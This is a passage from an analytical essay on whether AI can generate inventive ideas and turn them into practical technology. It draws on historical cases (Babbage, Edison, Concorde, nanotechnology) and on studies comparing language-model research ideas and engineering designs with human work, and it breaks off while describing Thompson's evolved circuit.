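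The Science Museum's success doesn't show that the Analytical Engine would have worked, because the Analytical Engine was much larger and Babbage left only a trial piece of its calculating section, now a Science Museum exhibit. In 1878 a committee that included the mathematicians Arthur Cayley and W. K. Clifford (Ptak, 2019) considered whether anyone should build the rest, and advised against it. In its report, which Fourmilab reproduces, the committee wrote that a working engine might mark as decisive an era in computation as logarithms had. But the store alone needed 50,000 wheels, and the committee expected the engine to cost at least £10,000 and perhaps three or four times that. Most of the drawings were not good enough to send to a workshop, so nobody could be sure the design was complete. A single shaft would turn thousands of wheels, and the committee could not tell whether the engine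 would wear out or jam.

Swade notes that Babbage had inherited £100,000, so money was not an absolute barrier. The project lacked finished engineering drawings, evidence that the engine would be reliable, and customers. The committee also suggested giving up some of the engine's generality to make a cheaper multiplying machine, which was sensible advice in 1878. But generality later made computers so valuable that judging the design fairly on practicality would have meant dropping its best idea. The pioneers of electronic computing had to reinvent much of the design, mostly without knowing Babbage's work.

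### The incandescent lamp

In 1802 the chemist Humphry Davy made a strip of platinum glow by passing a current through it. Useful lamps took almost eighty more years. A filament has to get white-hot without melting or burning. Platinum was expensive and melted if it got a little too hot. Carbon was cheap and very hard to melt, but it burned away in the air left inside the bulb until Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865 made much better vacuums possible.

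Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States both had carbon lamps working by the end of the 1870s. Edison wanted to light whole districts from one power station, so the price of copper for the wires determined what he looked for in a filament. A 100-watt lamp draws 1 ampere at 100 volts and 10 amperes at 10 volts. The power that wires waste as heat rises with the square of the current, so the 10-volt lamp needs wires with 100 times as much copper to waste no more power than the 100-volt lamp. The 100-volt lamp avoids this expense, but its filament needs a resistance of 100 ohms instead of 1, so it has to be long and thin.

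In October 1879 Edison's team got a carbonised cotton thread to burn for about half a day. They then tried thousands of plant fibres and found a bamboo that lasted more than 1,200 hours. In September 1882 his Pearl Street station in New York began supplying about 400 lamps. By his own later account, the first lamps from his factory cost $1.10 each to make, and he sold them for 40 cents. He lost money for three years before new machinery and processes brought the cost below the price. The cost eventually fell to 22 cents. Gas lighting remained a serious rival until after lamp makers learned to draw tungsten into wire, around 1910.

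Edison's good idea about resistance came from a calculation that an AI system could easily do. But he also needed a pump that someone else had invented, a long search through materials, a network of generators and cables, and investors willing to accept the losses.

### Why constraints multiply

If a machine works only when all its parts work, and the parts fail independently, its chance of working is the product of their chances. A machine with 100 parts that each work 99 per cent of the time works 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6 per cent of the time. Difference Engine No. 2 has 8,000 parts. If it needed all of them, it would have at least an even chance of completing a calculation only if each part failed no more than once in about 11,500 calculations.

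Economists call this O-ring logic. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modelled production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the product. In this model, output rises steeply with workers' skill. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold.

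Frey's weakest-link argument in the Taipei Times is that if AI takes over discovery, the bottleneck in invention moves to the remaining stages. If an invention has to get through ten stages, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, it gets through all ten 34.9 per cent of the time. A perfect idea-generating machine at the first stage raises that to only 38.7 per cent.

Improving the remaining stages also becomes more valuable. If eight of the ten are already perfect, perfecting a ninth adds 9 percentage points, compared with fewer than 4 for the first. Similarly, in Gans and Goldfarb's model in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), partial automation can raise workers' income because it raises the value of the tasks that machines can't yet do. Frey expects people to move towards such tasks and become "the world's most decisive bottlenecks".

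Frey thinks people will keep the work of making designs feasible and practical because much practical knowledge is not written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because blueprints did not show what they wanted to know, such as the order of the work and how people on the shop floor solved problems. Frey considers the objection that companies could put cameras and sensors everywhere, and answers that workers might not share what they know and that European privacy law would hinder this. The legal point seems weak, since laws differ between countries and can change. The point about unwritten knowledge is stronger, but it shows only that AI systems would have to learn some things in factories, as Ford's workers did.

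The multiplication is right, but it leaves open who must do the remaining tasks. If AI systems could also run trials and factories well, the bottleneck would move again, perhaps to the time side effects take to appear in patients. AI software goes through fewer stages than a medicine, but it has its own bottlenecks.

Engineers can also make a machine with many parts reliable by adding backups. If each of the 100 parts has a backup, a pair fails only once in 10,000 times and the whole machine works 99 per cent of the time. This requires twice as many parts, and the calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. Each of Challenger's booster joints had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold stiffened both.

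### Experience curves

The fall in the cost of Edison's lamps is an example of a common pattern. In 1936 T. P. Wright published a study of the cost of building aircraft that led to what is now called Wright's law. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Cost is then proportional to y^(−α), where y is cumulative production and α measures how fast the technology improves. A typical fall is 20 per cent, so the 200th item costs 80 per cent as much as the 100th.

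If the cost of a lamp falls by 20 per cent each time total output to date doubles, cutting it from $1.10 to 22 cents takes about seven doublings, a roughly 150-fold increase in cumulative output. That fits Edison's recollection that he made twenty or thirty thousand lamps in the first year and eventually made them by the million, though it is only one man's memory.

To explain why costs follow such a curve, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derived one from a model of trial and error. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. At each step, a randomly chosen component changes, which also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. The change is kept only if it lowers the total cost of the chosen component and those that depend on it.

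With a single component whose new cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t). Early improvements are easy, but as the cost falls, a random change is less likely to beat it and saves less when it does. With groups of components, improvement is harder still, because several new costs have to come out low together. The general result is:

α = 1 / (γ × d*)

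Here γ is the difficulty of improving one component, and d* is the complexity of the design. If every component affects the same number of components, counting itself, d* is that number. When γ × d* is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. When the product is 3, each doubling reduces the cost to 2^(−1/3), or 79 per cent, of its previous level, which is close to the typical figure.

The formula gives a rough idea of what many AI inventors could achieve by trial and error. If they raised the cumulative number of attempts a thousandfold, the cost would fall by a factor of 1,000^α. A technology with γ × d* = 3 would become ten times cheaper, while one with γ × d* = 10 would only halve in cost.

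In real designs, some components are harder to change independently than others. In the model, a single component can come to dominate the cost if every change that might improve it also alters many other components. The simulated cost then hardly moves for a long time and drops suddenly when that component improves, so there can be long periods of little progress even when costs fall steadily on average.

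AI might do better than this calculation implies. McNerney and colleagues say an intelligent designer should beat random search, and that γ partly reflects how effective inventors are. They also suggest that designers could speed up improvement by reducing the connections between components. In the example above, a redesign that lowered γ × d* from 10 to 3 would make later attempts far more productive, and finding such a redesign takes creative insight.

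The model is plausible but not established. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing it with the histories of real technologies but did not do so in the paper, and they admit that γ is difficult to measure separately. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that such models leave out the exchange between science and technology. That omission matters because trying different filaments, however many, would never have produced Sprengel's pump. Wright's law is itself a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. An AI system may also learn less from a thousand attempts in a simulator than a factory does from a thousand attempts on real machines.

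### Exploratory engineering

Unlike Concorde's designers, who had to satisfy airlines, exploratory engineers have no customers, and they have sometimes been right decades before anyone could build what they described. Epoch AI gives two examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got into space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed worldwide communication through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before anyone used satellites this way.

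Tsiolkovsky's argument rests on one equation:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket needs a velocity change of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to drag and gravity. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket has to start at about 8.5 times its final mass, which is difficult but possible. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre a second at best, so the rocket would have to start at about 12,000 times its final mass.

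This was right about gunpowder, but ruling out all solid fuels would have been a mistake. Chemists later made much better ones, and in 1961 an American rocket that used only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit. When an exploratory engineer shows that a machine is possible with known means, the result lasts, but a finding that known means are not enough may be overturned by a later invention, such as a better fuel. Clarke's proposal was also less complete than it now looks. He got the orbit right but expected the satellites to be crewed space stations.

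Epoch AI admits that it selected these successes to make its point and that the record would look worse if it included all the failures. Nobody keeps a list of the failures, and designs that never worked are easy to forget. Designs that nobody has built yet can be counted as possible successes indefinitely.

Molecular nanotechnology is the best-known case of this kind. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, replied in 2001 that the manipulators would have "fat fingers", too big to all fit around a reaction, and "sticky fingers", which would not let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that his design didn't need a finger for every atom, and that ribosomes, which assemble proteins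 in living cells, show that molecular machines can build things. Smalley objected that enzymes and ribosomes need water and can make only the kinds of material that living things make.

They disagreed largely about whether Drexler's calculations covered what might go wrong. Researchers at IBM showed that single atoms can be placed when they spelled out their company's name with 35 of them in 1989. Manufacturing is much harder, because if a device has a million atoms and each placement works 99.9999 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of the devices come out perfect. The US National Research Council, in *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, and called for experiments. Drexler made a serious case that part of his idea was feasible, but he could not establish that it was practical, and nobody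 has built the factory he described.

The dispute now matters for AI because some forecasters expect superhuman AI to produce such technologies very quickly. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft near the speed of light would likely arrive within a year or two of AI systems starting to invent on a large scale. Epoch AI objects that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes choosing one technology, stating assumptions about the AI workers, such as their number, their speed and the machines they control, and estimating how long they would take. The only public example it knows of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system. Binder finds that such a system could double in size within weeks if robot labour were abundant.

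Epoch AI also responds to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If someone showed that a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, it would follow that smarter systems could too. If those billion systems probably could not, people could at least debate which further abilities would make the difference.

Such a study seems worth trying, but Concorde suggests that its estimates would have wide margins of error. Concorde's backers misjudged the real cost of development by a factor of three and a half, even though the aircraft used a familiar metal and engines based on an existing type. The study's list of steps would probably be more useful than its final date, because the list would separate steps that need more thought from those that need materials or time.

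### Scarce designers and a slow world

AI could have helped Babbage a great deal with his drawings. Before the Science Museum could start building, its team had to specify tolerances, materials and finishes for 8,000 parts, and the Analytical Engine needed far more of this work. An AI system that could do this work cheaply would also have shown whether the design was complete, but it would not have convinced Airy that the country needed more tables.

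The lamp is a more mixed case. An AI system that understood carbon well might have avoided testing most of the thousands of fibres. But checking that a filament lasts 1,200 hours takes 50 days. Edison could test many at once, and lamp makers later learned to shorten the wait by running lamps above their normal voltage, which wears them out sooner by a predictable amount. Somebody still had to run some lamps at normal voltage to find out how voltage affects a lamp's life. Good designers can replace a lot of waiting with calculation, but they usually need some real-world experience to know which calculations to trust.

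Of the three cases, Concorde is the least encouraging for the broad version of premise 2, because its engineers solved most of their design problems and the airlines still did not want it. But three cases is a small sample, and these are famous partly because people found their failures or delays interesting.

The historical record also understates the value of ideas, because it shows what obstructed the designs people thought of but omits the designs nobody thought of. Telegraph engineers had electrical relays, which are switches worked by an electromagnet, by the end of the 1830s. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer made from more than 2,000 of them. Relays in Babbage's time were cruder and batteries were poor, so it isn't certain that anyone could have built such a machine then. But Babbage may have spent decades on brass wheels when telegraph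 offices were already using a more promising component. If so, the main thing missing was the idea of computing with relays.

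## Experiments that compare ideas from AI with ideas from people

A machine that could supply missing ideas, such as the idea of computing with relays, would be valuable no matter how slowly factories worked. The most direct way to test whether language models can do this is to ask models and people for ideas on the same subject and have experts compare them.

In the standard experiment, people and a model answer the same brief, which might be a research topic with a form to fill in. The experimenters put all the answers into one style so that the prose doesn't reveal which came from the model, and experts score them without knowing who or what wrote each one. The experts usually give separate scores for novelty, feasibility and value, where value might mean how exciting an idea is or how well they expect it to work. This tests premise 1, that AI can originate inventive ideas, but only as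 far as an expert can judge an idea from a few pages of description.

### Proposals from 2026 models

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a blind comparison of research proposals from AI agents with published papers. They gave the agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write the proposals. The agents ran on six language models, four of them released in 2026. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals alongside 96 papers that researchers published in the same areas during 2026.

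On a scale of 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. The proposals were close behind on presentation (58.2 against 62.5), further behind on feasibility (63.8 against 75.4), and furthest behind on expected success (50.4 against 70.7).

This comparison puts AI at a greater disadvantage than the standard one does. Researchers usually try an idea before they publish it and drop the ones that fail, so the papers, unlike the proposals, had already passed a test. The blinding was also weak, because reviewers labelled the proposals as AI work 86 per cent of the time and the papers only 39 per cent of the time. Most of the six models were smaller and cheaper than their developers' best. Proposals from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though not on feasibility or expected success. Reviewers saw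 only 16 of its proposals.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to measure research taste by checking how often the agents' proposals matched what researchers went on to do. The agents identified the same problems much more often than they proposed the same approaches. One 2026 paper, for example, was about AI systems that predict how their surroundings will behave and have to adapt when those surroundings change. The researchers adapted their system by adjusting small additions to its neural network. An agent that had identified the same problem proposed leaving the network unchanged and having the system look up records of past events.

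Researchers matched one another's approaches only 4 to 7 per cent of the time, so a low match rate is not necessarily a failing. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched best but got the lowest ratings. Proposals with no counterpart among the 2026 papers scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that had one. If the agents had been finding good directions that people had overlooked, the unmatched proposals should have scored at least as well, unless reviewers undervalue what they haven't seen before.

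### The 2024 study

The best-known experiment of the standard kind is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which used a model that is now old. Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to write one idea each. Each idea had to fit one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving answers to mathematical questions. All seven topics concerned prompting, which means changing the instructions a language model receives instead of retraining it.

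Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, and the experimenters removed duplicates and used the same model to rank the rest. The 49 top-ranked ideas formed one set, and Si picked a second set of 49 by hand from the same output. A language model then rewrote all the ideas, human and machine, in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling them apart. The ideas received 298 reviews from 79 researchers.

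The model's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The overall scores were almost the same, at 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers', though the model's ideas that Si picked by hand scored 5.34. For feasibility, the model's ideas scored 6.34 and the researchers' 6.61. That gap is small enough to be chance, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, although *HindSight* (2026) summarises it as a finding that AI ideas are less feasible.

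The researchers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, which is close to the middle. The experiment therefore compared a selection from thousands of machine ideas with people's ordinary ones. That seems fair for judging what somebody gets by asking a model, because a model can produce thousands of ideas for very little money. It is much weaker evidence of how people's best ideas compare with a model's best.

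### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

The three researchers then had people carry the ideas out. As Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) report in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each completed one randomly assigned idea without knowing its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results blind. The scores before and after were as follows, on a scale of 1 to 10:

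| Measure | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once, so they do not establish that people's ideas were better.

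Part of the fall may have occurred because the first scores were high by chance. These 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the full sets of AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. A group that scores unusually well the first time tends to score less well the second time. But a fall from 5.5 to 4.13 would still be large, and the scores for people's ideas hardly changed.

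Before anyone had tested the ideas, reviewers tended to assume that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea was worth publishing "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, along with missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had not considered.

The model was also worse at proposing feasible work. In six of the projects based on AI ideas, and none of those based on human ideas, the researcher replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. One of these projects aimed to make a language model's answers suit different cultures. The idea had impressed a reviewer because native speakers would judge the answers, but the researcher had a language model judge them instead, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. These changes explain only a little of the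 fall, since Si and colleagues got the same result when they left out all six projects.

This matters for premise 2, about turning ideas into practical technologies, because if an idea's score on paper is a poor predictor of how it turns out, someone has to try it. The model's 4,000 ideas on a topic included only about 200 distinct ones. Carrying out all 200 at 103 hours each would take 20,600 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. AI agents that ran the experiments themselves might greatly shorten this for ideas about software. The projects also ended with a short paper, so even a success would show only that a method is feasible. Since every idea was about prompting, scores might fall by a quite different amount in another field.

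### Ideas for physical devices

Engineering contests can judge ideas by measured performance instead of experts' opinions. In October 2023, six pairs of mechanical engineers at a Norwegian university had 48 hours and about $30 to build a device that would fire a foam dart as far as possible. Five pairs were fifth-year students who worked as they liked. The sixth pair, who had just graduated, followed only ChatGPT's instructions (mostly from the GPT-4 version) and reported back to it on how each prototype performed.

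ChatGPT's spring-powered launcher came second with a shot of 14.8 metres, behind a compressed-air launcher that reached 37 metres. The other four launchers reached 8.1, 6.6, 5.1 and 0.1 metres, and cold weather had weakened rubbery parts in two of them. One AI-led team, one task and one shot per team are too little evidence to rank anyone, but the record of the conversation shows where the model helped and where it didn't.

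GPT-4 was good at listing ways to propel a dart and at diagnosing faults. When a spring bent sideways, it correctly diagnosed buckling and suggested putting a tube around the spring. It first recommended compressed air, which the winning design used. But when the pair reported a broken pump and no coupler that fitted the valve, it switched to a spring straight away, although the workshop had 3D printers and machine tools that might have made an adapter. It then kept refining the spring launcher after the changes had stopped improving it, until the organisers told the pair to ask for something else. Its instructions were so vague that the pair needed 18 exchanges to produce the first testable prototype. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well have suggested making an adapter.

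In *AI-powered inventive design*, Livotov and Mas'udah (2025) gave newer chatbots problems that already had patented solutions. One problem was a jar lid that is hard to open because of the vacuum inside the jar and the friction in the thread. The patent splits the lid into a disc that seals the jar and a separate ring that screws down over it, so the user can start turning the ring before it lifts the disc. Two versions of ChatGPT and one of Google's Gemini together produced 150 ideas, some of which came very close to the patented design.

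That is weak evidence of originality. The patent dates from 2003, so it may have been in the training text, and one of the general hints in the prompts was to split the cap into separate parts. The chatbots deserve some credit for rating that hint among the most promising of 63. But Livotov and Mas’udah found that ideas across all their tasks often lacked the detail an engineer would need to act on them, and they did not give the same brief to a group of people for comparison.

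### How varied the ideas are

A model can easily generate thousands of ideas, but generating more makes a great one more likely only if the ideas differ. If one idea in 1,000 is great, a set of 4,000 independent ideas has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one great idea, but a set of 200 has only an 18 per cent chance.

In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two ideas as duplicates if the similarity of their lists was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic were left after they removed duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer as the model generated more, so asking for another 4,000 would have added few new ones.

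More recent models also cover a narrower range than people do as a group. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified earlier work that each had built on. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of that earlier work and asked for a new idea, so the models started from roughly where the researchers had. Another language model then sorted every idea into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. To measure how widely the ideas were spread, they used normalised entropy:

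H = −(1 / log₂ 7) × Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas in category i. H is 1 if the ideas are spread evenly over the seven categories and 0 if they are all in one. If half of a source's ideas were in one category and the rest were divided evenly among the other six, H would be 0.82. The human papers scored 0.93 on motivations, and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. The models scored higher on methods, between 0.72 and 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the human papers.

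The most common motivation for the models' ideas was that two lines of work were separate and should be connected. It appeared in 47 to 64 per cent of their ideas, but only 12 per cent of the human ones. In Boden's terms, much of the models' output was combinational creativity. People were more likely to take an existing method and replace one part of it. Two models were also tested with lengthy reasoning before answering, and this narrowed the range of ideas further in both. In one of them, the share of connecting ideas rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

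The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for research gaps across several papers, although Chen, Zhao and Cohan report that other wordings made little difference. A more serious problem is that thousands of people wrote the human papers, and any one of them might be as repetitive as a model. But the whole group is still the relevant comparison if thousands of researchers start taking their ideas from the same few models.

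Some of this narrowness seems easy to fix by assigning topics. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of each proposal had no equivalent in similar proposals from the same model. In machine learning systems, one of their four areas, the model K2 Horizon scored 49 per cent when its agents chose their own topics and 83 per cent when a program gave each agent a topic from the existing literature. The human papers scored 85 per cent. But the more varied proposals were hardly any closer to the ideas that researchers pursued.

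### Whether raters can recognise a great idea

Experts often disagree about individual ideas. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The same check gave 72 per cent agreement for papers submitted to a large AI conference, where reviewers can see results as well as plans.

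Average ratings are more dependable than individual judgments. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared pairs of AI ideas and cast over 6,000 votes. People who judged the same pair often disagreed, yet the ranking of the AI systems hardly changed when the team left out half the voters at random. So blind ratings can show which of two sources has better ideas on average, even if nobody can reliably say which of two ideas is better.

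For technology, the quality of the best ideas may matter more than the average. Suppose one inventor's ideas average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, each of the second inventor's ideas is about seven times as likely to score above 8, despite the lower average. In the 2024 study, overall scores varied slightly more among the model's top-ranked ideas than among the researchers' ideas (standard deviations of 1.34 and 1.16). The best of the model's top-ranked ideas averaged 7.5, compared with 6.7 for the best human idea. With two to four reviews per idea, these differences could easily be noise.

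The samples are also far too small. If one idea in 1,000 is great, a set of 49 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. A 95 per cent chance would require about 3,000 ideas. Carrying them all out would cost about $6 million in wages, at 103 hours each and the $20 an hour that Si and colleagues paid. A large AI company could afford that, but most university groups could not.

There is little evidence that trying only the ideas experts like would work, though it would take less work than trying them all. In the 2025 study, scores before execution were mostly only weakly correlated with scores afterwards. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them, though this finding is based on just 24 ideas.

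Language models are not yet reliable judges of ideas either. *HindSight* takes ideas from models that know only the literature up to a certain date and compares them with papers published later. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), it found that language-model judges can overvalue ideas that sound novel but never lead to influential work. However, this kind of test gives no credit for a good idea that nobody has pursued.

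Ratings of feasibility are an even poorer guide to whether something will be practical, partly because experimenters define feasibility differently. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), an idea is feasible if a typical researcher with a PhD could realistically carry it out in one or two months. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) counts only technical feasibility and leaves out resources. Neither definition covers whether anybody would prefer the result to its rivals, so Concorde, which few airlines bought, would have scored well under the second.

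The 2025 study did not rate feasibility again after the work was done, but it shows that feasible ideas can still be poor. Only one idea was too vague to carry out. The rest were feasible in the sense that somebody carried them out, but their overall scores averaged less than 4 out of 10.

An idea may also score low on feasibility because it is original. *More Than Can Be Said* argues that ideas with new mechanisms rest on assumptions nobody has checked, so they look less feasible than familiar ones, as a hovercraft would have in 1950.

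## Engineering designs made by machines, in simulation and in hardware

Engineers can settle some disagreements about a new design by calculating how it would behave. A simulator's score for a bridge or a radio circuit doesn't depend on who designed it or how familiar it looks. But no simulator models everything, and a program that tries thousands of designs is likely to find some that score well only because of what the simulator omits.

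### Engineering problems for language models

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 problems from nine fields, including robotics, structures, control systems and computer chips. For example, a model might have to design a controller that holds a stirred tank at a set temperature. Infinitely many controllers would work, so there is no answer key. A program runs the model's design in engineering software and checks each requirement, such as how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots. Designs are scored out of 100, with partial credit for meeting some of the requirements, but a design passes only if it meets them all.

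OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the older GPT-4o. In robotics, o3 passed 63 per cent of its attempts, but in mechanical systems it passed only 24 per cent. No model passed any of the five problems on analog chips, which handle continuously varying signals.

Guo and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by hand. For one of them, o4-mini, a third of the errors came from missing engineering knowledge and a quarter from breaking a limit stated in the problem. Another 19 per cent came from using a memorised or textbook solution without adapting it, and only 9 per cent were mistakes in calculation.

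The models did better when Guo and colleagues gave them their scores and simulation logs and asked them to try again. After ten rounds on 71 of the problems, o3 passed almost 60 per cent. That is a large improvement, but it also suggests that some problems were beyond the model, because ten independent attempts at each problem, each with a one-in-three chance of passing, would solve 98 per cent of them. The analog chip problems remained unsolved.

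All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested how well downloadable models turn descriptions of mechanical systems into simulations, and found that newer and larger models keep doing better. Researchers are also giving models better tools. The agent in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026), for instance, works on EngDesign problems with MATLAB, software many engineers use for such calculations.

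Even a perfect score on EngDesign would be weak evidence of creative insight, because each problem comes with a reference design that already meets all the requirements. A high score would show that a model can do ordinary engineering, which is valuable but would not establish premise 1. *VEHBench* (2026), a newer set of problems about devices that generate electricity from vibration, is designed to show which stage of the design process went wrong, which could help separate bad ideas from good ideas that a model carried out badly.

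### Building machines from parts

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models more freedom. The models designed machines in Besiege, a computer game in which players build machines from parts, using 27 kinds of block, including wheels, hinges and springs. A model lists the parts to add, in order, and where to attach each one. The game then simulates the finished machine and scores it. In one task the machine has to travel as far as possible, and in another it has to throw a boulder.

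The better models usually chose a suitable type of machine. For throwing, this was often a pivoting arm with a holder for the boulder. But they attached parts facing the wrong way, left out supports, or described one machine and then built another. Feedback from the game helped them correct such errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.5 points for its first throwing machines and 15.7 after revising them.

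Zhang and colleagues also ran a program that put parts together at random within the rules of the game, so a generator's credit can be measured, as suggested earlier, by how much better it does than chance. Codex 5.5, a version of OpenAI's coding agent, averaged about 44 points for its first vehicles, compared with 5 for the random program. In throwing, it was hardly better than chance. Codex averaged 1.4 points when it could look at pictures of its machines and 0.25 when it couldn't, while the random program averaged 0.9. The best of the random program's first eight machines scored 5.7, about twice Codex's best. After feedback, Codex's best machine scored 6.6 and the random program's best scored 4.6.

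With at most eight machines in each group, luck could explain much of this. But the contrast between the tasks makes sense, because a vehicle will work if it is stable and its wheels face the right way, while a catapult also has to release the boulder at the right moment.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as the reward. Its best machine improved, but mostly because the model adjusted the details of a design it already had. Its output also became less varied during training. People new to the game switched between small fixes and complete redesigns, while the language models tended to keep adjusting their first idea. GPT-4 did the same with its spring-powered dart launcher in the Norwegian contest.

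Zhang and colleagues point out that the game leaves out material properties, manufacturing tolerances, safety margins and cost. A good score therefore shows little about whether a machine would be practical. The successful machines were also familiar types, such as carts and catapults.

### Models that imitate past designs

Unlike language models, many AI systems for engineering are trained on existing designs, such as aircraft wings, and generate new ones with similar statistics. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) argues that similarity is the wrong goal. It shows two bicycle frames that look almost identical, except that one has a small gap where two pieces should meet. Most measures of similarity would treat the frames as near-duplicates, but under the same load one bends more than a hundred times as far as the other.

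Similarity also limits how much better the new designs can be. A model scores perfectly on similarity if its designs have the same statistical distribution as its training designs. Suppose such a model learned from 4,000 frames and generated 500 more. The new frames would be equivalent to 500 extra draws from the same population, so the chance that the strongest of all 4,500 was a new one would be 500 ÷ 4,500, or 11 per cent.

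MIT News' *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate* describes a team's test of three models that generate bicycle frames. The team trained the first only to imitate thousands of existing frames. It generated realistic frames, but none was much better than the existing ones, and some were heavier and weaker. They trained the second for good performance as well. It generated lighter and stronger frames, but some had parts that overlapped in physically impossible ways. For the third, they added rules about which shapes are physically possible, and it produced the best frames.

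The objection that AI only interpolates is roughly right about a model that learns only to imitate, but adding a measure of performance can take a model beyond the designs it learned from. People still had to choose lightness and strength as the goals, and the improvements were calculated rather than tested on real bicycles.

### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes a program that designed an electronic circuit by evolution and tested every candidate on a real chip rather than in a simulator.

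The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used one corner of it, 10 cells by 10, and a string of 1,800 bits specified a complete circuit. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this trivially easy, but Thompson did not provide one, and many people thought the task couldn't be done without it. Each cell reacted in less than 5 billionths of a second, and the circuit had to keep track of the slower tone's cycle, which lasted about 200,000 times as long.

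The program worked as follows:

1. It generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the total output during each burst.
3. It gave each circuit a score, called its fitness.
4. It copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by combining and mutating circuits, with the fitter ones more likely to become parents. On average it changed 2.7 bits in each new string.
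5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations.

The formula for fitness was:

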